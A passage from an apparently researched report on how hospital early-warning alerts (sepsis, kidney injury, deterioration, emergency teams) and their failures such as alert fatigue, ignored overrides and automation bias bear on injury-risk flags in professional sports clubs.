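Prompt confirmation appears to lower mortality by 3.3 points, as in the real study, but only because closely watched patients had their alerts confirmed sooner and also got better care. The real study's adjustment would remove some of this bias, but it can't correct for anything the hospital didn't record, such as how many patients each nurse had that night. Differences in illness could bias the result in either direction. Clinicians may be slow to recognise sepsis in patients with several other serious illnesses, who are more likely to die anyway. They may also hurry to the patients who look worst, which would make a fast response look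 less useful than it is.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, calls the TREWS study a trial and suggests that involving nurses and intensive care doctors in the design was a major reason for its results. That may be right, but the TREWS study can't show it.

The evaluation of CHARTWatch in Toronto had a better comparison group. CHARTWatch alerts staff to patients at risk of deteriorating and puts those at high risk on a set care pathway. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, notes that nurses also used the risk information to decide whom to monitor and how to assign patients. Verma and colleagues (2024) compared 13,649 general medicine admissions from before and after the system started. They also followed 8,470 admissions to the same hospital's specialist medical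 wards, which had no alerts.

Deaths among general medicine patients who were not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, an adjusted relative risk of 0.74 (interval 0.55 to 1.00). On the specialist wards, they fell from 2.1% to 1.9%, a relative risk of 0.89 (0.63 to 1.28). Dividing the first relative risk by the second gives a rough estimate of what the alerts added, 0.83 (about 0.5 to 1.3), so the system may have prevented many deaths or none. Because the count excludes patients receiving palliative care, it could also fall without anyone living longer if alerts lead to more palliative care.

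Arabi and colleagues point out in their protocol that before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts can also mislead because an alert may simply find more mild cases. If a hospital recognises 100 patients with sepsis and 20 die, the death rate is 20%. If an alert then identifies another 50 mild cases, of whom one dies, the rate falls to 14% even though the alert has saved nobody. A club could make the same mistake if its new protocol leads physiotherapists to record more minor strains, because the average recorded injury will be shorter even if players recover no faster.

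### Alerts without a response, and a response without calls

Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, are a useful test of what an alert achieves alone. The software only has to detect a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, so it doesn't need to forecast anything. If inaccuracy were the main obstacle to effective alerts, these should work well.

In a trial published in 2015, Wilson and colleagues randomised 2,393 patients with kidney injury at one American hospital. For half of them, the system paged a clinician and a pharmacist and linked to treatment guidelines. According to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*, the alerts didn't change how clinicians managed the injury or significantly increase referrals to kidney specialists. The odds of death were 1.16 times as high with alerts (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.68),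 so the trial found no benefit and couldn't exclude some harm. The review also describes a smaller British study that reached similar conclusions when the medical team got advice by phone, so a call from a person isn't necessarily better than a message.

Wilson and colleagues then ran a larger trial, published in 2021, with 6,030 patients at six hospitals. Overall, the alerts made no difference to the combined risk of worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death (relative risk 1.02, 0.93 to 1.13). But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. Those hospitals contributed only 765 patients, so the difference amounts to about 27 deaths, and the trial didn't establish a cause. It may be due to chance, since researchers who examine several subgroups will sometimes find apparent harm in one. The result is still a serious warning, because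 a pop-up that offers no new treatment seems harmless.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies of 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths with alerts. Patients with alerts were less likely to develop more severe kidney injury or to receive painkillers that can damage the kidneys, and they had more specialist consultations and more dialysis. Alerts can change what clinicians do, at least in some hospitals, but patients don't necessarily live longer.

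Some researchers think an alert needs to be followed by a care bundle, which is a fixed set of actions. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports fewer deaths after a South American teaching hospital introduced both. The researchers acknowledge that more of the later patients had stayed at the mildest stage of kidney injury, which may have contributed to the fall in deaths. Results also seem to depend heavily on study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies of kidney alerts, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. The three earlier randomised trials were less favourable. This difference is a good reason to discount the results for the Advance Alert Monitor, TREWS and CHARTWatch somewhat.

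The MERIT trial, published in 2005, mainly tested the response to alerts. It randomised 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce a medical emergency team, which any member of staff could call when a patient met set criteria, or to carry on as before. Emergency calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the team, compared with 3.1 in the control hospitals. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions and unexpected deaths did not clearly differ, at 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the team and 5.9 without it (p = 0.64).

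Among patients in the MERIT hospitals who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%, so the team could not help the rest. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell over the study in both groups combined, so a hospital that compared only its own figures before and after might have credited its new team. A later study of 292 Australian hospitals, which Escobar and colleagues cite, found that mortality was already improving before rapid-response systems were introduced, though it found some additional improvement among low-risk patients.

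### When the model learns what staff already suspect

The best-known failure is a sepsis prediction model that Epic, a company that sells electronic health records, included in its software. Many American hospitals used it. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives its sensitivity as 33% and its precision as 12%. Together with the reported specificity of 83%, these figures imply that the model flagged about 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, so no response protocol could have helped those patients.

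Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Timing may explain part of the range. According to the 2026 commentary, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but only 63% using data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% using data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Its predictions relied partly on signs that clinicians were already worried.

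Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital. The second combines many decision trees, trains on each hospital's own data and uses a newer international definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems, the second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. That is a large improvement, but precision was still low and the number of alerts high. The researchers advise hospitals to test the model locally, plan how staff will handle false positives and silence some alerts. The study measured how well the model predicts sepsis and did not test whether using it saves lives.

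Few studies of sepsis warning models measure more than accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies in emergency care, found only three that did. One was a randomised trial in Thailand that found a modest change in care. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the other group.

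A model that learns from staff's suspicions can still be useful, because an alert that tells one doctor nothing new may be valuable to a colleague. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial that randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, and used a model based on what nurses recorded about their patients. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the warning system and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients, and patients also went home sooner. A plausible explanation is that nurses write more when they are worried, and that the system alerted physicians who would otherwise not have known of their concern. However, a fall of about 40% in deaths is surprisingly large, and another trial should confirm it before anyone relies on it.

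### Which part does the work

The table compares the alert systems with the emergency team. It leaves out the Epic model because Wong and colleagues tested its predictions but not a response to them. A dash marks an item without a clear figure or rule.

| System | Alert rate | Who confirms | Time limit | Fixed actions | Design | Result for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | 15% of ward patients | Treating physician | None; unanswered pop-ups return | Nurse informs physician, who records a verdict | Wards randomised to start dates | Adjusted risk 0.85 (0.77–0.93); no unadjusted difference |
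| Advance Alert Monitor | One a day per 35 patients | Remote nurse, then bedside nurse | 12-hour warning; no immediate response required | Record review, bedside assessment, call to physician | Staggered start, mostly not random | Adjusted risk 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| TREWS | – | Treating clinician | Three hours, used only to compare patients | Confirmation, then treatment | Prompt against later or no confirmation | 3.3 points lower if prompt (1.7–5.1) |
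| CHARTWatch | – | Ward clinicians | – | Care pathway for high-risk patients | Before and after, with comparison wards | Adjusted risk 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| Kidney alert, 2015 | 10% of patients screened | Nobody | None for a response | None; link to guidelines | Patients randomised | Odds 1.16 (0.81–1.68) |
| MERIT | 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions | Staff who notice the criteria | – | Emergency team attends | Hospitals randomised | No clear difference |

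The four systems with encouraging results all ask a clinician to assess the patient or give a verdict, while the 2015 kidney alert, which only informed people, showed no benefit. This fits the idea that the benefit comes from the response to an alert. But the systems also differ in disease, model, staffing and study design, and any of those could explain the pattern. MERIT also complicates the idea, because it had the most substantial response in the table and still showed no clear benefit.

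SCREEN and the Advance Alert Monitor have almost the same adjusted result, 0.85 and 0.84, although SCREEN uses three vital signs and a pop-up while the Advance Alert Monitor uses a trained model and a chain of dedicated nurses. Perhaps the details matter less than getting somebody to look at the patient. Alternatively, both results may partly reflect what tends to come with a new system, such as training and managers' attention. The SCREEN hospitals ran a sepsis awareness campaign for all staff from the beginning, which should have helped both groups, but wards also had training sessions just before their alerts became visible.

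Separating the effect of the alert from that of the response would require a trial in which every ward has the same alert and only some have the agreed response. None of the trials in the table did this. A hospital can reasonably conclude that an alert without a response, or a response that nobody triggers, is a poor investment. The evidence doesn't show whether a hospital should next spend money on a better model or another nurse, though Kaiser's results offer reasonable support for hiring the nurse.

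### What does not carry over to sport

The reductions in deaths can't be used to estimate how many injuries a club would prevent. Even if cutting workload worked as well as hospital treatment did at Kaiser, where the adjusted risk of death fell by 16%, the gain would be small. Only eight of the 626 Irish rugby flags were correct, and preventing 16% of those eight injuries would mean 1.3 fewer injuries. That is one injury prevented for about every 490 flags, compared with one death avoided for about every 26 alerts at Kaiser.

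Most of that gap comes from precision. Kaiser's threshold corresponds to a risk of at least 8% in the next 12 hours. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that Stanford Hospital set its deterioration alert at a score where precision was 20%. The best rugby model had a precision of 1.3%, and it raised flags more often than Kaiser's system, at one for every 22 player-sessions compared with one a day for every 35 patients. A nurse who finds something wrong with one flagged patient in five has a much better reason to take the next alert seriously than a physiotherapist whose flags are nearly all false.

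Clubs also differ from hospitals in staffing. Kaiser spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, and Escobar and colleagues doubt that many other hospitals could afford the arrangement. A single club couldn't afford round-the-clock reviewers and doesn't need them, since most of its flags can wait until the morning before training. A league or a group of clubs with the same owner might share a reviewer, but that person wouldn't know the players, and a club physiotherapist's check is useful largely because the physiotherapist does.

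A hospital alert usually leads to more care, while a confirmed flag in sport takes away training or playing time, so players have more reason than patients to hide a symptom. In Kaiser's sequence, one named person reads the record, another examines the patient and the first follows up. A club can copy the record review, but how well the examination and follow-up work depends on whether the player trusts what will happen after he says that his hamstring hurts.

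## When alerts are ignored, delayed or explained away

A correct flag can become useless because a player hides a tight hamstring or because staff mishandle the warning. The analyst's message may go unread, or the physiotherapist may read it and dismiss it. The physiotherapist may also find a problem and tell nobody, or tell the coach, only for the player to sprint anyway. Each of these failures appears differently in a club's records.

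Hospitals have studied this for longer. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* uses the term "afferent limb failure" for cases where a patient meets the criteria for an emergency call but staff make it late or not at all. Staff may fail to detect, record or act on the abnormal signs. Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, found such failures in 22.1% of 285 calls at a Portuguese hospital. The sample leaves out patients for whom nobody called, so the true share was probably higher.

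### Flags that nobody sees

According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. The figure doesn't show whether anyone saw the other 87%, since some nurses may have read an alert and gone to the patient without clicking on it.

Some alerts go to people who can't use them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appears by accident when an outpatient clinician opens a patient's record, and another that interrupts doctors who open the medication list before the pharmacists have finished with it. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a chart for another purpose. In some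 of the studies covered by *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, staff switched alarms off because earlier ones had exhausted the nurses.

This failure appears in a club's records as a flag with no recorded reader, or one sent to somebody on his day off. The remedy is for the physiotherapist named for that day to confirm that he has the flag. Evidence from interviews supports naming one person. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 qualitative studies covering 599 participants. One London surgeon said that things had improved for junior staff once a single resident covered the ward all week, because they had one contact who would not be off site or in the operating theatre.

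### Alert fatigue

Even when alerts reach the right people, they respond to a smaller share as the alerts accumulate. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders about recommended care and almost none of the warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

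Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, about 30% less for each extra reminder. The table shows what that would mean for a hypothetical clinician who accepts 40% of reminders when there is one per visit.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 5 | 10% | 48 |

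If the pattern held exactly, a fourth reminder would reduce the total number that clinicians accept. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit. But the figures compare different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

Repetition also mattered. About a quarter of the reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians overrode 88% of the repeats if they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. Ancker and colleagues found no sign that people get used to an alert over the months. The response rate peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders, and that one was for flu vaccination, which many patients had already had by late in the season. An earlier trial they cite did find a decline in the response rate, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks,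 so familiarity may matter for some alerts.

One possible reason people ignore alerts is probability matching, which means responding to a signal about as often as it proves true. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* gives the example of a light that is green 70% of the time and blue 30%. People who match predict green 70% of the time and are right on 58% of trials, but they would be right on 70% if they always predicted green.

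With 77 false flags for each correct one, a physiotherapist who matched the share of flags he checked to the share that were correct would check only eight of the 626 rugby flags. Each flag he skipped would have a 98.7% chance of being false, so each decision would look reasonable. But if he chose the eight at random, he would have only about a 10% chance of checking even one of the eight players who were about to get injured. If a check is worth the time, he should do it for every flag. Otherwise, the club should raise the threshold.

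False alarms can also worsen people's response to correct warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports two laboratory experiments on road hazards. In one, participants located hazards about 0.4 seconds faster with warning sounds that were 80% reliable and erred only in timing. In the other, the errors included false alarms, and the sounds gave no benefit. The experiments also differed in how often hazards appeared, which may explain part of the result.

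Override rates remain high. An older review that Ancker and colleagues cite put them between 49% and 96%, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from 2026, still describes rates above 90%. Clinicians override more carefully targeted alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break the drugs down. From 2020 to 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings (37%), with yearly rates between 34% and 40%. They overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% otherwise. They probably dismissed many of these warnings because they thought the patient already tolerated the drug, not because they were too tired of alerts to read them.

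An override does not prove alert fatigue, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also argues. In an older study of drug interaction alerts, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged only 158 of 496 overrides, about a third, inappropriate. A club should worry less about the total number of overrides than about an override rate that rises when staff are busy. A physiotherapist who checks nine flags in ten during quiet weeks but four in ten during busy ones is probably dismissing flags for lack of time.

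Reducing the number of alerts may not change much by itself. In one hospital, pharmacists still overrode 86% of alerts after irrelevant ones were removed, down from 93%. Muting repeat alerts can even do harm. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated muting and found that the AUC of Epic's updated sepsis model fell to 0.53, close to guessing. The paper suggests that early false alarms silenced later alerts in patients who did go on to develop sepsis. This is another reason to keep checking a player's scores every day while the club mutes his repeat flags.

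### The Tagovailoa case

Staff can also take a warning seriously, investigate it and still explain it away. A well-known example, which did not involve AI, comes from American football. On 25 September 2022, an opponent tackled Miami Dolphins quarterback Tua Tagovailoa, who fell on his back and hit his head on the ground. He grabbed his helmet, shook his head several times, took a few steps, stumbled and fell.

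The team's medical staff and an independent brain-injury consultant watched the video and examined Tagovailoa in the locker room. He had hurt his back and ankle earlier in the game, and he told them that the tackle had made his back worse and his back had caused the stumble. They accepted this explanation, and the team doctor cleared him to play after talking to the consultant. According to WABE's *The NFL and players union agreed to an updated concussion protocol*, Tagovailoa and his head coach also cited a back injury after the game.

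The NFL and the players' union reviewed the case and found that neither the doctor nor the consultant had examined Tagovailoa's back during the concussion check. Both had relied on an earlier examination by other staff, which presumably took place before the tackle that he said had aggravated the injury. The reviewers concluded that staff had followed every step of the protocol but that the outcome was "not what was intended". The league's agreement with the union limits such reviews to whether staff carried out each step, so this finding doesn't show that their judgement was sound.

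*NFL and players union agree to updated concussion protocol* (Levenson, Dotson and Sottile) reports that Tagovailoa was later hospitalised for a concussion. The review doesn't establish that he already had one on 25 September, since he showed no symptoms in the locker room or during the rest of the game. But the staff's reasoning was weak either way, because they used a back injury to rule out a brain injury without examining the back.

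The league and the union then added "ataxia", defined as abnormal balance, coordination or speech caused by a neurological problem, to the signs that automatically end a player's game. The change helps because a diagnosis by any one club or independent doctor involved now prevents the player from returning. But doctors must still decide the cause, so if they blame a stumble on a player's back, they could conclude that he doesn't have ataxia. A rule based on the visible sign alone would close that gap, but it would also remove some players who had only hurt their backs.

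A club can require staff to check an innocent explanation for any flag that same day before accepting it. A physiotherapist who attributes a player's short stride to an old ankle injury should examine the ankle. When reviewing records, the club can look for explanations with no examination or measurement behind them, especially ones that staff use repeatedly.

### Requiring a reason for each override

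Requiring a written reason lets others see why staff dismissed an alert, but critics object that people will enter anything to get rid of the form. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which examined more than four million overrides in two Saudi hospitals, supports this objection. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of the overrides. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which identifies who decided but not why. Of the reasons staff typed themselves, 68% were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

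*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable example. The alert recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure, and doctors had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it. They overrode 59.6% of the alerts, mostly for plausible reasons such as planning to repeat the blood pressure measurement, though one doctor just typed "x". Another 14.6% of the alerts ended with "remind me next visit", which required no justification, and the researchers suspect that some doctors chose it to avoid giving a reason.

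Still, the alert seems to have worked. In the randomised trial, doctors who saw it ordered the recommended kind of treatment more often than those who didn't (49.9% against 34.6%), and their patients' blood pressure improved more. An alert can therefore be useful even if people override it most of the time. The trial doesn't show whether requiring a reason helped, because the other doctors saw no alert. Forcing a response may also cause mistakes, since four patients appear to have received prescriptions their doctors didn't mean to write. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that the evidence on requiring a reason comes from single-site studies, which show only that it is feasible.

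Staff can also give a sensible reason for overriding an alert and then do nothing. In the older study of drug interaction alerts, the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended" (44%), which protects a patient only if someone does the monitoring. A club's form should turn each promise into a task. If the physiotherapist chooses "will watch him in training", the system should prompt the physiotherapist at noon to record what he saw. The club should also require reasons only for important overrides, such as lifting a restriction after a confirmed flag, so that there are few enough for the doctor to read. If nearly every entry gives the same reason, or staff complete five within a minute, they are filling in the form without considering the answers.

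### Checked but not passed on

Under the NEWS2 rules described earlier, a score of 5 or more calls for an urgent assessment. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) covers evenings, nights and weekends in a respiratory unit in Nottingham. Nurses recorded 8,971 such scores, and only 586 of them (6.5%) led to an urgent medical review.

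This is less alarming than it looks because the scores came from 765 admissions, with about 12 scores per admission, and a doctor doesn't need to return for every high score if a treatment plan is already in place. Some patients with lung disease always score high, and others were already receiving all the treatment doctors thought appropriate. When a score of exactly 5 led to a review, the doctor changed the treatment only 38% of the time. But about 7% of patients who never had an urgent review died in hospital, and Gonem and colleagues can't tell how many of them a review might have saved.

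The interviews that O'Neill and colleagues collected help explain why staff don't call when they should. In seven of the 18 studies, staff feared a reprimand or looking stupid. In eight, emergency teams had responded badly to earlier calls or failed to come. Hierarchy was a barrier in eight, including cases where ward doctors accused nurses of going over their heads. In five, staff were too confident that they had the patient's condition under control. Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025), in *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, interviewed six Canadian nurses and concluded that nurses themselves overcomplicate the decision to call. Interviews can identify these reasons but can't measure how often each one prevents a call.

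In *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation*, Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,068 emergency calls and found that each hour between the first abnormal signs and the call was associated with 3% higher odds of death within 30 days. A ten-hour delay would correspond to about 34% higher odds. The data exclude patients who recovered without a call, so they may exaggerate the harm of waiting.

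One remedy is to let anyone escalate without permission or an abnormal score. Staff in the interview studies said a formal score gave them licence to call across the hierarchy, and one said "once you call you're protected". Their judgement is also useful. *Outcomes and predictors of in-hospital mortality* covers 3,841 patients who moved to intensive or step-down care after an emergency call. Staff worry contributed to 64% of the calls and was the only reason for 22%, so a rule that accepted only abnormal measurements would have delayed or prevented about one call in five. The study leaves out patients who stayed on the ward, so it can't show how many calls prompted by worry were unnecessary.

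Another remedy is to make calls mandatory when set criteria are met. A Californian hospital described in *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* required staff to call when a patient had two of eight warning signs. Staff called 88 times per 1,000 admissions, about ten times the rate in the MERIT hospitals that had an emergency team. The hospitals, criteria and periods differ too much for a fair comparison, but a gap this large suggests that a mandatory rule can overcome some of the reluctance to call.

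A club can get a similar effect with a timed default. If the physiotherapist records a finding and has not passed it on by 10:00, the software sends the restriction to the fitness coach and the doctor. There is little direct evidence for this approach, but a junior physiotherapist doesn't have to choose to interrupt the head coach. A club may need it if its records show long gaps between findings and messages, or a season in which only the senior physiotherapist escalated anything.

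### Passed on and not acted on

*Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system* describes the introduction of an emergency team at a Nigerian teaching hospital. Nobody came to 11 of the 95 calls, and the team's four members never all attended the same one. Those who missed calls said they were busy with other clinical work. A club will have the same problem if the doctor who should examine a flagged player is operating at another hospital every Thursday, so whoever is assigned to receive alerts needs time to respond to them.

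In sport, warnings more often get through, but staff then face pressure to have the athlete play in the next match. *Return-to-Play Practices Following Hamstring Injury*, a worldwide survey of 131 football teams, found that problems with hierarchy, such as pressure from management, were the largest group of challenges practitioners named (27%). Waśkiewicz cites a survey of American college clinicians in which a substantial minority reported pressure from coaches or athletes to clear concussed athletes too early, but warns that this may not hold for professional leagues. In *Exploring athletic trainers' experience and perceptions*, 15 trainers described coaches who wanted athletes to play, 17 described resistance from students and parents, and two said they had felt no pressure.

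In *Protect the Player, Protect the Game*, former professional rugby players disagree about how common this was. One said that coaches never pressed players to stay on the pitch, while another remembered a lot of pressure to return to it. A third said an overbearing coach could get his way unless a "strong personality" ran the medical side. A player's safety shouldn't depend on the doctor's personality, which is another reason for the medical minimum restriction proposed earlier.

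After every restricted session, the analyst can check the GPS data the club already collects against the restriction. If the physiotherapist ruled out sprinting for Thursday's session and the GPS unit recorded six sprints, somebody ignored the restriction or never heard of it. The club should record a deliberate breach as an override and check whether overrides cluster before important matches.

### Players who stop reporting

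All of these steps rely on what the player says, and he may have reasons to withhold information. Direct evidence on whether players do this is limited and mixed. *A Qualitative Study of 11 World-Class Team-Sport Athletes' Experiences Answering Subjective Questionnaires* describes two earlier interview studies. In one, most of the nine athletes said they answered monitoring questions honestly. In the other, four of the eight admitted sometimes withholding the truth because they feared punishment for not filling in the questionnaire. Compulsory questionnaires, like compulsory override reasons, can produce answers that mean little.

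*A One-Season Prospective Study of Illnesses, Acute, and Overuse Injuries* suggests that some young track and field athletes played down problems to protect their place in the national team, but it did not measure this. In *Injury and Illness Prevalence and Incidence in Swedish Olympic Athletes*, athletes reported no health problem in almost two-thirds of the weeks in which they reported pain. They may have regarded the pain as a normal part of training, so under-reporting isn't necessarily dishonest. It still deprives staff of a useful warning, because earlier research in football found a higher risk of time-loss injury after a player reported a complaint.

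*Monitoring Training Effects in Athletes* recommends a culture in which athletes trust that they won't lose playing time or selection because of their answers. Players will judge that promise by what happens to the first teammate who reports a sore hamstring before a big match. The club can check its own records by listing the players who reported a symptom and counting how many started the next match they were fit for. It can also track the share of injured players who had reported nothing in the week before. If that share rises after a player has lost his place over an honest answer, the others have probably learned not to report symptoms.

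## When alerts are approved without a real check

A club's records show the failures in the previous section, such as an unread flag or a finding that nobody passed on, but they don't show when a physiotherapist simply agrees with the model. He opens each flag on time, enters a result and signs it, and the record looks the same whether he examined the player or only glanced at the score.

Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias. People accept a machine's output over their own evidence, and they assume all is well when it raises no alarm. At a club, staff may accept a wrong flag, treat an unflagged player as cleared, or let the score influence what they find in an examination. Over time, they may also lose their skill at examining players. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

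### Accepting a wrong flag

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of what happens when physicians get wrong advice from a language model, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians were recruited in Pakistan, and all had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

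Physicians who saw the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

The control group had good advice on the same three cases, so part of the 28-point gap may be help that the other physicians missed. No group worked without the language model, so the results don't show how the physicians would have done alone. It is also unusual for half of the advice to be wrong, and the results come from a preprint.

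*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include a comparison without advice. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions.

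Experience protected people less well in the best-known earlier study, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The researchers gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms and told them the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

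People may defer less in ordinary work than in such experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could hardly distinguish them. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote, but the notes would also be similar if the physicians had barely used the chatbot.

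A physiotherapist has not had ten correct suggestions in a row to win his trust. If his model is as imprecise as the best Irish rugby model, he is more likely to start ignoring its flags. He could still accept a wrong flag by finding something to justify it, such as a tight muscle, which many professional players have mid-season.

### Taking no flag as clearance

Someone has to respond when a model raises a flag, but nobody has to decide anything when it doesn't, so staff can take the absence of a flag as good news without noticing. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating medical AI, calls this "AI omission trust". It predicts that the problem gets worse as people trust a system more, because the more sensitive they believe it to be, the more the absence of a flag seems to prove that nothing is wrong. The paper does not test this theory, but the results of a 2026 experiment on mammograms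 largely matched its prediction.

According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, researchers led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham asked ten readers to interpret 60 cases, first alone and then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those cancers fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% when they used the AI.

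Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, concludes that the AI's reassurance made the readers search less. But on the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze only about 6% less often and for about 4% less time at each point. Unless the change was much larger around the tumour itself, many readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless.

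The readers handled false alarms better. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. This was a pilot study in which everyone read without the AI first, so the order may explain some of the changes. Still, the results suggest that the readers questioned the AI's marks but not the cases it left unmarked.

This matters a lot in sport because injury models miss so many injuries. The best Irish rugby model flagged only 8 of 54. Suppose a physiotherapist working without the model would notice something wrong in 30% of players who are about to get injured, and a flag raises this to 50% because he examines the player properly. The last row of the table assumes that his attention to unflagged players falls by the same proportion as the mammogram readers' sensitivity did.

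| | Noticed among the 8 flagged | Noticed among the 46 unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapist without the model | 2.4 | 13.8 | 16.2 |
| With the model, equally attentive to everyone | 4 | 13.8 | 17.8 |
| With the model, less attentive to unflagged players | 4 | 7.6 | 11.6 |

The 30% and 50% are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. The model can add at most one or two players, and a fall of about 12% in attention to everyone else would cancel that gain. A club should therefore keep asking the whole squad about symptoms, and its display should not label anyone "low risk" or colour them green.

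The Nottingham researchers suggest that vendors should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms, but without increasing the number of prompts, which slowed the readers down. A club faces the same conflict when it lowers its alert threshold.

### Anchoring on the score

A person who sees a number before making a judgement tends to start from it and adjust too little. This is called anchoring, and it can influence a physiotherapist who does not intend to defer to the model. If he knows the model gave a player a score of 0.71, he may treat a slightly weak squeeze test as a finding, when he would put the same result in an unflagged player down to an ordinary bad morning.

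Examining the player before looking at the AI's alert may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. In a 2026 experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists rated 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. The radiologists followed the AI in 36.1% of the altered cases when they saw its rating first, and changed a correct rating to match it in 33.9% when they recorded their own first.

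So making a judgement first gave almost no protection when the radiologists could revise it afterwards. But it left a record of what they had thought, which is why the earlier rule keeps the physiotherapist's original finding unchanged. The club could add that he may change his conclusion only after examining the player again, because otherwise the risk score is the only new information he has.

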